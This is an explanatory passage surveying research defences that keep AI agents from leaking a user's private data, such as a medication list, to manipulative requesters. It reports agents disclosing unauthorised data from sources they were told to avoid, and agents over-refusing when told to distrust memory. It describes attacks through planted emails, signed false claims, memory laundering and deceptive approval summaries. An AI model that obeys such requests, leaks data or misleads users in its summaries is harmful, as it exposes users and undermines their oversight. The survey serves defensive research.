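Bagdasarian and colleagues gave AirGapAgent the same questions as the ordinary agent. This table uses the easier subset of cases.

| Model | Protection under attack, ordinary agent | Protection under attack, AirGapAgent | Utility without attack, ordinary agent | Utility without attack, AirGapAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 45.2% | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 37.6% | 92.0% | 74.1% | 65.5% |
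| GPT-4 | 31.4% | 86.8% | 79.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral Large | 34.8% | 90.9% | 87.1% | 83.2% |

Protection at least doubled for every model. The drop in utility ranged from less than one percentage point for GPT-4 to about ten for Gemini Ultra, whose minimiser sometimes left out items the task required.

The minimiser's errors varied by type of data. On the full set of cases, it removed the medication list every time the list was private, but it failed to remove age in half of the cases where it should have, and exercise habits in 60%. Removing an item doesn't always conceal it. Bagdasarian and colleagues point out that a model that isn't given the user's gender may still guess it from an email address.

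The defence depended heavily on how specifically the user described the task. When the description named only a domain, such as health care or recommendations, average protection fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, even though the requesters were asking plain questions. Protection fell from 95.7% to 50.0% for film recommendations but stayed at 100% for the doctor's appointment. A minimiser given only the domain "recommendations" can't distinguish a request for a film from one for a restaurant or a holiday, so it probably keeps data for all three. Lena's request was fairly specific, but if she had asked her agent to "sort out my knee", it would have had much less information to work with.

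### A policy for each task

AirGapAgent restricts the data an agent holds. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) applies a similar separation to actions. In its system, Conseca, a language model reads the user's request, the documentation for the agent's tools, and any context the developer has marked as trusted, such as the user's address book. The model then writes a policy for that one task, with a reason for each rule. Ordinary software checks every action against the policy, so an attacker who deceives the agent still can't change how its actions are checked.

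In one example, a user called Alice asked her agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy allowed the agent to send email only as Alice, to work addresses, and with "urgent" in the subject line. It prohibited deleting anything. A policy for Lena's booking could allow email only to the clinic's domain. That would stop the list from going to a stranger at another address, even if the minimiser had included it, but it wouldn't stop the list from going to the coordinator, who writes from inside the clinic.

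The agent completed an average of 12.0 of 20 tasks with Conseca, 14.0 with no policy, and none under a fixed policy that prohibited all changes. Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email from an employee asking for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to be forwarded. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. Tsai and Bagdasarian describe these results as preliminary, and one planted email is little evidence of how the system would handle a determined attacker.

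In a more demanding evaluation, *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of actions that would achieve the attacker's goal. Lists of permitted tools in the style of Conseca ruled out 82.7% to 86.8% of attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of mostly short tasks, but only 32.4% on Toolathlon. Toolathlon's tasks are longer, and the attacks used tools that the tasks themselves needed. These lists were cruder than Conseca's own policies, which also restrict details such as the recipient, so the figures may understate what Conseca can do.

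The researchers' system, Sapien, writes policies based on what the agent has already done and seen. If a user asks the agent to refund whoever paid her last week, the policy can require the agent to read the transactions first, and then allow a payment only to someone who appears there and only for the amount they sent. Sapien ruled out 93.2% to 95.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo and 64.6% in Toolathlon, and agents completed nearly as many tasks as without a policy.

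More than 80% of the remaining attacks on each benchmark depended on meaning, usually the meaning of something the agent wrote. This is a serious gap for privacy, because a rule can limit Lena's agent to emailing the clinic, but whether an email reveals too much about her health depends on its content. Sapien can use another language model to judge that content, but Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker could fool that model too.

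### Firewalls in both directions

*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) describes firewalls that filter both what the agent reads and what it knows. The first firewall converts each incoming message into a fixed set of fields, such as room type and price per night. A language model does the conversion, then ordinary software deletes anything that doesn't fit and replaces free text, such as a hotel's name, with a label like "hotel_1". There are no fields for urgency, flattery or invented backstories, so these never reach the agent.

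The second firewall makes the user's data less specific before the agent receives it. For example, a home address becomes a region and an exact age becomes "adult". Like the minimiser, this firewall never receives the requester's messages. It follows rules that a language model has derived from earlier conversations and that apply to a whole domain, such as travel planning.

The researchers tested the firewalls on ConVerse, the benchmark in which outside services ask for private details and give reasons that fit the task. Across travel, property and insurance, the share of privacy attacks that succeeded against GPT-5 fell from 84.7% to 10.2%. In travel planning, the share fell from 88.5% to 29.3% with only the data firewall, 20.7% with only the message firewall and 7.8% with both. The travel plans were about as good as before.

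A 2026 version of the paper also retested AirGapAgent's approach with GPT-5. Before each conversation, a model decided whether each item in the user's files was relevant to planning a trip, and the agent received the relevant items in full. Privacy attacks succeeded in 67.3% of cases with this approach and 5.5% with the two firewalls. The 67.3% rate is far worse than the 2024 results, but the task was much broader, covering restaurants, activities and insurance, and the requester had many turns instead of one.

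Abdelnabi and colleagues blame the all-or-nothing filter, which passes on every detail of anything the task might need. That explains why 76.2% of attacks succeeded when the information was useful for the trip. It explains less well why 64.6% succeeded when the information was irrelevant to the trip, since a good filter should have removed it. The comparison also favoured the firewalls somewhat, because their rules came from conversations involving the same two fictional users. This advantage was probably small, because in the main travel test, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded in 6.4% of cases for those two users and 9.1% for two others.

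Giving the agent less specific data could help protect Lena's privacy. Her physiotherapist may only need to know that she takes a blood thinner, and an agent that held only that fact would have less to leak than one with her full medication list.

The message firewall would help her less, because it removes persuasion but not false statements. In travel planning, the firewall drops a request for prescription details because there is no field for it. A clinic's messages would probably need fields for the sender's role and for questions about medication, and "treating physiotherapist" would fit the role field whether or not it was true. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that false data in a valid field gets through, and add that removing the persuasive language may even leave the agent with fewer reasons to be suspicious.

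### Data the agent can still reach

All these limits assume that the agent can't get the withheld data some other way. In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when it can. They gave web agents a summary containing the information a task required, but the agents could still open other sources, such as folders and logged-in accounts. A website's form then asked for something missing from the summary. The agents often searched the other sources for it, where a person might have left the field blank. While searching, they picked up further private details, which the form's guidance encouraged them to add.

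Across six models and four kinds of task, one of them a medical intake form, the average rate of unauthorised disclosure was about 37%. The website did not need a false identity or a claim that anyone had consented to get this information. Cheong and colleagues counted every optional field as unauthorised, so the figure includes some details that a user might have been happy to give.

Agents instructed to use only authorised sources still disclosed unauthorised data in 77% of the tasks they completed, and they completed only 30% of tasks. A check on each field just before submission removed over 96% of the disclosures without reducing the completion rate further. AirGapAgent's second model therefore needs to be blocked from accessing the vault, not just instructed to avoid it. If it can open Lena's patient portal, it can find the medication list that the minimiser left out.

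### When the need first appears in the message

The main objection to fixing the context in advance is that some legitimate reasons for sharing arise only later. After reading Lena's booking, her physiotherapist might choose a treatment that is dangerous for people on blood thinners. Even a perfect minimiser couldn't have learned this from her request. The same problem arises in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's travel refund example, where the department head's approval first appears in the same email as the request for the money.

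Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe contextual policies and firewalls as "only early steps" towards judging whether an action is appropriate. They are partly assessing their own work, since both worked on the firewalls and Bagdasarian also worked on AirGapAgent and Conseca.

The utility figures from 2024 don't measure this loss. In that experiment, the task and the type of data determined whether an item was appropriate to share, so honest requesters never needed anything that the task didn't already imply. Gemini Ultra's ten-point drop came from needs that the minimiser could have foreseen, and it would be larger if requesters also had needs that nobody could have foreseen.

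Tsai and Bagdasarian call a version of this problem a fundamental limitation of their approach. If a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in her manager's email, the policy writer can't determine which actions to allow without reading the email, which it is not supposed to trust. Sapien leaves a gap in the policy for such requests, then fills it in from the source the user named once the agent has fetched it.

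Lena could use this by telling her agent to give the clinic any information requested on its intake form. The agent would be acting as she authorized, but whoever controls the form would be writing part of the policy. In their security tests, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that a gap filled from an attacker-controlled source would permit every action. The method also can't help when the need comes from someone Lena never mentioned.

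When a requester needs information that the task didn't mention, AirGapAgent refers the request to the user. In Bagdasarian and colleagues' example, a doctor needs lifestyle information that the second model can't supply. If the user approves, this amends the privacy directive to let the agent share that one item. The rest of the vault stays inaccessible, and a genuine requester gets an answer after a delay.

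Escalation takes up the user's time. With Gemini Ultra, AirGapAgent failed to answer 11.3% of the appropriate questions. If all of those had gone to the user, she would have been interrupted about once for every nine appropriate questions, and more often whenever someone tried to get data they shouldn't have. In *Context is Key for Agent Security*, an earlier version of the Conseca paper, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) expect policies written for each task to require far fewer confirmations than fixed policies, and so to tire users less. They did not test this, because Conseca did not yet ask users about blocked actions.

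Sapien avoids interrupting the user by reporting each blocked action to the agent, which can then try something else. On Toolathlon, agents recovered from 84% of blocks within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 31% of blocked actions were followed by a permitted one, mainly because the policy had blocked a step the task required. An unforeseen medical need resembles the AgentDojo cases, because if the physiotherapist needs to know about blood thinners and the policy forbids telling her, the agent has no other way to help.

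The user may also make the wrong decision. The 2024 experiment did not measure how well real people judge escalated requests. Suppose Lena's agent forwards the message as "Your physiotherapist needs your medication list before Thursday". The agent has dropped the sender's address and stated an unchecked claim as fact. Lena knows whether she has a booking and whether she agreed to anything at the front desk, but she may not know who wrote the message. If she trusts her agent and taps "approve", a stranger gets a list that the minimiser had kept from him.

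## Checking claims through a channel the requester does not control

No single source can verify every claim in a message about Lena's medication list. The clinic can confirm who works there but not what Lena wants. Each claim therefore needs its own check, and a check is useful only if the requester can't control the answer.

### What each check establishes

To verify identity, the agent can rely on an authenticated account or a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. The agent has to get the account address or public key from somewhere other than the message, such as the confirmation Lena received when she registered. A signed credential from the clinic could also establish that Daniel Moss is its intake coordinator, provided the clinic can withdraw it when he leaves.

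Consent needs a record that the requester could not have made. Lena could create one by ticking a box in the clinic's patient portal under her own login. A "patient agreed" note that Moss typed into the booking system would only record his own claim. Zhang and Yang's search produced an identity-checking procedure that met this requirement by waiting for a reply from the subject's own account.

In an emergency, the agent can call back on a number it has looked up itself. Hospital staff may refuse to tell an unknown caller whether Lena is a patient, since they have to protect her privacy too. The agent doesn't need that confirmation to ask for the emergency department and pass on the information about blood thinners. If the story was false, the agent has disclosed one fact about Lena to a hospital employee and nothing to the person who invented the story.

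The same approach works for the clinic. If the agent sends the list to an intake address it already had, instead of replying to the message, a stranger who wrote the message won't receive it. Moss could still get the list if he reads that inbox, whether or not he should have it.

| Claim | Check | What a positive result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer is Daniel Moss | A signature or account that the agent knew before the message arrived | Whoever controls that key or account sent the message | Whether someone stole the account, and whether the message is true |
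| Moss is the intake coordinator | A current credential or staff record from the clinic | The clinic gives him that job | Whether coordinators may see medication lists |
| Lena agreed | Her own answer, or a record that only she could have created | She agreed to those terms at that time | Whether the permission still applies and covers this request |
| Her treatment requires the list | The physiotherapist, reached through the clinic's published number | The clinician says she needs it | Whether she is right, and what she will do with the list later |
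| Lena has collapsed | A call to the hospital's published number | The agent is speaking to the hospital, which may confirm the emergency | Whether staff will confirm it, and how long that takes |
| The list belongs in this form | A fixed rule on the purpose, destination and field for each item | The list goes only where the rule allows | Whether the rule is right, and who reads the form |

None of these checks can establish what someone will do with the list after receiving it. Lena has to rely on the clinic's legal and professional duties for that.

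### Why a signature does not make a statement true

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a protocol for messages between AI agents that separates who sent a message from whether its claims are true. In the main example, one agent asks another to refund $120 on an order and says that a person called Alice approved refunds of up to $200. Existing protocols can authenticate the sender, but that doesn't show that Alice gave the approval, because an agent controlled by an attacker can sign a false statement.

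Proof-carrying messages (PCM) attach evidence to each claim. The process has four steps:

- The sending agent's tool calls go through a separate service, the signer, which records them in a log. The agent can't write to this log, and nobody can change an old record without changing a short fingerprint of the whole log.
- For calls that matter, a separate program runs the tool and reports the result to the signer. If the agent runs the tool itself, the signer marks the result as the agent's own report.
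- When the agent sends a message, it attaches the log records that support each claim, along with proof that they are in the log. In a log of a million records, about 20 short codes are enough to prove this for one record. The signer then signs the whole message.
- The receiver checks the message against public keys it already trusts and marks each claim proven, unproven or failed.

A claim that rests only on the agent's own report can never be proven. To prove an approval, the agent needs linked records of the proposed action, the request for approval and the person's answer. An earlier draft required only the answer. Because agents name their own actions, an agent could get Alice to approve reading a file under the name "refund-81-approved", then present her answer as approval of a refund.

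Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages from real runs of the software, 712 of which contained lies. There were 16 kinds of lies in all. The table shows how many of the false messages a receiver would have accepted under different checks. For the deployed protocols, Ghosh tested models built from their specifications.

| What the receiver checks | False messages accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
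| Nothing beyond plain Agent2Agent, a common protocol for messages between agents | 712 |
| Only the signer's signature on the message | 643 |
| The strictest of six deployed protocols | 504 |
| Three deployed protocols combined | 365 |
| PCM | 10 |

The signature check caught forged and altered messages but accepted 90% of the lies. All ten lies that PCM accepted cited a real event that no longer supported the claim, such as tests that passed before someone changed the code. Lena's old permission for her knee operation would cause the same problem. Ghosh suggests that receivers should refuse evidence beyond a certain age.

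PCM proved 76 of 78 honest claims. It failed to prove the other two because the software recorded a website's "not found" reply as a failure, although the agent had reached the site. Ghosh had set targets of no accepted lies and at least 99% of honest claims proven, so PCM narrowly missed both. The results cover only lies its designer thought of. In the first round of tests, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies, including a $5 approval presented as approval for a $50 refund, and Ghosh changed the protocol in response. All of PCM's guarantees depend on an honest signer.

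PCM can currently prove four kinds of claim: that tests passed, a person approved something, the agent reached a website, or the agent wrote a file. It could not prove that Lena agreed aloud at the front desk, because an entry Moss made himself would be much like an agent's own report. If Lena had approved the request through her own login, the three linked records could show what she approved.

### Who is entitled to make the claim

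Models can mistake a valid signature for evidence that a statement is true. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) had an agent choose between two software packages, one of which falsely described its competitor as discontinued or otherwise deficient. The agent chose the package with the false description in all 72 trials. When the researchers attached a valid signature, the agent still chose that package in 69 trials, and in half of its replies it cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. Labelling each description as its publisher's own statement made no difference. The agent repeated the label but still relied on the claim.

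Louck and colleagues propose checking a publisher's *standing*, meaning whether it is entitled to make claims about the subject in question. Access-control logic already has a way to express this. If K is the clinic and s is a statement, the reasoning is:

- K says s;
- K controls s, meaning that K's word is enough to settle s;
- therefore s.

The clinic's signature supports only the first line, that Moss works there. The agent may accept that statement because the clinic can confirm whom it employs. The clinic's signed statement that Lena consented is still a claim about someone else, which only she can confirm.

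When Louck and colleagues used standing to decide which descriptions to act on, the check stopped 130 of the 131 attacks that had succeeded without it and changed none of 348 honest choices. But it doesn't catch false claims that a publisher makes about itself. A clinic that exaggerates what its own treatment requires would pass, so standing helps more against forged consent than against an invented need.

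### Text that may inform but not authorise

An agent still has to read messages it can't verify, because they may contain useful information. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) summarises how to treat them: "Data can inform; only authority can authorize." A stranger's message can prompt Lena's agent to look up the clinic's number or ask Lena a question, but it can't give the agent permission to send her list.

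Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, turns this into a rule that software enforces just before an action. Write W for text that an outsider could have written, and X for a protected field, such as the recipient or the approval status. The rule is

W ↛ X, unless W → D → X,

where D is a value that trusted software has checked and released for that one field. For example, an error log may name the file that caused a failure. Software can check that the file exists and release its name as the file to edit. The same log can't choose which tool the agent uses or mark the edit as approved.

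Under this rule, the word "approved" in an email never fills the approval field, but an approval number can if trusted software finds the matching approval in its own records. A message describing an emergency creates an exception only if the user's policy already provides for one and the required evidence is present. The system also checks what the action would do and whether it should happen at all. It ties all these permissions to one exact action, so changing a detail afterwards invalidates them.

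The tests suggest that such a gate is needed. Openly available models proposed unauthorised values for protected fields in 196 of 300 cases in one set of adversarial trials. Commercial models did so in 85 of 400. In another test, which checked only that actions had the right format, outsiders' text still reached protected fields in all 192 cases. With the full system in place, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised actions in runs that included tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark and 400 coding tasks.

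Agents safely completed 231 of the 400 coding tasks. Of the rest, 73 failed because the software couldn't read the model's output, 61 because the proposed change had no authorisation, and 35 because the change went ahead but didn't solve the task. Some of the 61 unauthorised changes may have been legitimate work that the policy failed to allow.

The absence of unauthorised actions shows that the software enforced its policies, not that the policies were right. An initial review of the policies for 24 kinds of action found 18 problems, including that ordinary language could count as approval. In Lena's case, the policy would have to specify what counts as proof that someone is her "treating clinician". If it accepted the requester's own description, the system could enforce the policy perfectly and still send the list to a stranger.

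AIRGuard applies the rule with a range of responses, from allowing an action to asking the user or blocking it. It also estimates how risky each action is, but this estimate can only make the response stricter. A frightening story about Lena could increase the checking but never reduce it. This avoids the problem with letting the requester's numbers decide how much checking is worthwhile. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, AIRGuard reduced the success rate of 91 attacks from 36.3% to 5.5%. On a second benchmark, agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 76.0% of legitimate tasks under AIRGuard, compared with 52.0% and 42.0% under two other defences.

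The rule gives less protection when the user has already authorised the agent to choose. In the package experiment, the user had asked the agent to install one of the packages, so the false claim changed which one it chose without making it exceed its authority. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, describe an agent whose review of a scientific paper is swayed by the paper's praise of itself. They propose that a decision should stay the same when someone adds irrelevant material. This requirement would rule out the effect of flattery, but it is harder to apply to a false claim of consent, which would be highly relevant if true.

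### A rule for each piece of data

An agent can put the wrong data in a message even when the recipient is authorised. *The Claws in Plain Sight* proposes a monitor that checks every field after the model has written it and before anything is sent. The monitor takes the destination from the tool's registration, the purpose from the current task, and the source of each value from a label attached to the data. It ignores the model's explanations and any claim of authority in the message.

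A rule for Lena might let the agent share her medication list only for treatment, only with the clinic's intake portal, and only in the field for current medications. The agent then couldn't copy the list into a general notes box or send it to the billing office. Even if Moss cited an audit requirement, his message couldn't change the rule.

The monitor can also track some information after the agent converts it into another form. In the researchers' example, an income of $175,000 places a customer in a "premium" tier. If the policy allows income to be used for financing but not for marketing, the monitor also blocks the word "premium" in a marketing message. This works only for conversions the developer has registered. If Lena's agent wrote that she takes "something to prevent clots", a monitor that checks for the names of her medicines would miss it.

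The researchers have tested the monitor only on a small scale, by replaying existing examples through it. In one test, it blocked all 12 prohibited messages. In another, it blocked all nine prohibited messages and allowed all three legitimate ones. These results confirm that the software applies its rules to known cases, but they give little indication of how many legitimate requests it would block in practice.

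### Memory that forgets where a claim came from

An agent's long-term memory, like the session summaries Fei and colleagues studied, can keep a claim but lose the note that nobody checked it.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that use memories a model condensed from outside text in an earlier task. When Qwen2.5-14B wrote the memories, attacks succeeded in 93.3% of synthetic cases. The paper's defence labels each claim with its source, stores the label where the model can't edit it, and gives the claim no more authority than its least trusted source. Actions such as purchases need a recorded confirmation from the user. In the tests, no unauthorised high-risk action got through as long as the labels were intact.

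Warnings written into the memory itself are less reliable. Kwon (2026) found in *Manufactured Confidence* that two commercial memory products turned a tentative remark about someone's promotion into a definite fact, and agents then granted that person access. With one of the products, an "unverified" tag reduced unauthorised grants from 72% of requests to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. Telling agents to distrust the memory made them refuse to decide even when the memory was correct. When the agents could also consult an authoritative directory, all three models tested made the right decision every time. The directory was always accurate, so this result only shows the value of a reliable second source.

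### Asking Lena

If Lena is available, asking her is the best check on consent. She can decide now, so the agent doesn't need the coordinator's story about the front desk. AirGapAgent likewise refers unexpected requests to the user. But Lena may be asleep or unconscious, and if she does answer, she may be relying on a misleading description of the request.

Agents usually write these descriptions themselves. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, discusses an attack in which a compromised agent shows the user a harmless summary while preparing to run a dangerous command. Weng's answer, called consent integrity, has four requirements:

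- trusted software describes the action from the action itself, without relying on the agent's account;
- the description includes every fact that matters for security, even if the agent has tried to hide it;
- the agent can't alter the approval screen or answer it;
- only the action that the user approved can go ahead.

The last requirement prevents an agent from getting approval for one message and sending another. The monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* ties each confirmation to a fingerprint of the complete message, so changing the recipient or adding an item cancels the approval. *AID-Guard* (2026) attaches permission to one unchangeable request and requires the agent to split a batch of separate actions unless the service can carry them out as a single unit. Under such a system, Lena could approve sending her medication list to the clinic, but not an open-ended request to share "whatever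 else they need".

Weng's prototype shows how difficult this is for computer commands, whose effects are often hard to read. It missed 10.0% of 1,330 known abuses of ordinary programs. On 28,798 examples of normal use, it marked 87.0% of commands as impossible to inspect and would have asked for approval in 95.9% of cases. Trusting more programs would reduce interruptions but let more abuses through. Weng did not build the protected approval screen or test whether people understood the descriptions. An email to a clinic is easier to describe than a computer command, but Lena would still have to read the description.

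People who face too many prompts stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had approved actions automatically, some of them to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

The earlier example of 1,000 requests, 50 of them forged, shows how much inattention can cost. Asking Lena about every request cost 50 there, on the assumption that she never made a mistake. If she approves every genuine request but also a share e of the forged ones, at a loss of 50 each, the total loss is

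50 + 2,500e.

The imperfect automatic check in that example led to a loss of about 60. Asking Lena does better only if e, the share of forgeries she mistakenly approves, is below about 0.4%, or one in 250. Asking her still beats refusing everyone, which led to a loss of 950, as long as she approves fewer than 36% of the forgeries. So it makes sense to run the automatic checks first and ask Lena only about what they can't settle.

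Even an honest agent may pass on the requester's claimed role and deadline as facts, which can influence her answer. Trusted software should instead show her the sender's actual address, the exact data and the destination, and state separately that nobody has confirmed his role. It should also show relevant earlier disclosures, since someone could collect Lena's details through several requests that each look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links an action to earlier ones and displays their combined consequences.

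Lena might still approve a false request because she is busy or expects to hear from the clinic, so even after she approves, her agent should send the list only to the clinic's known intake address.
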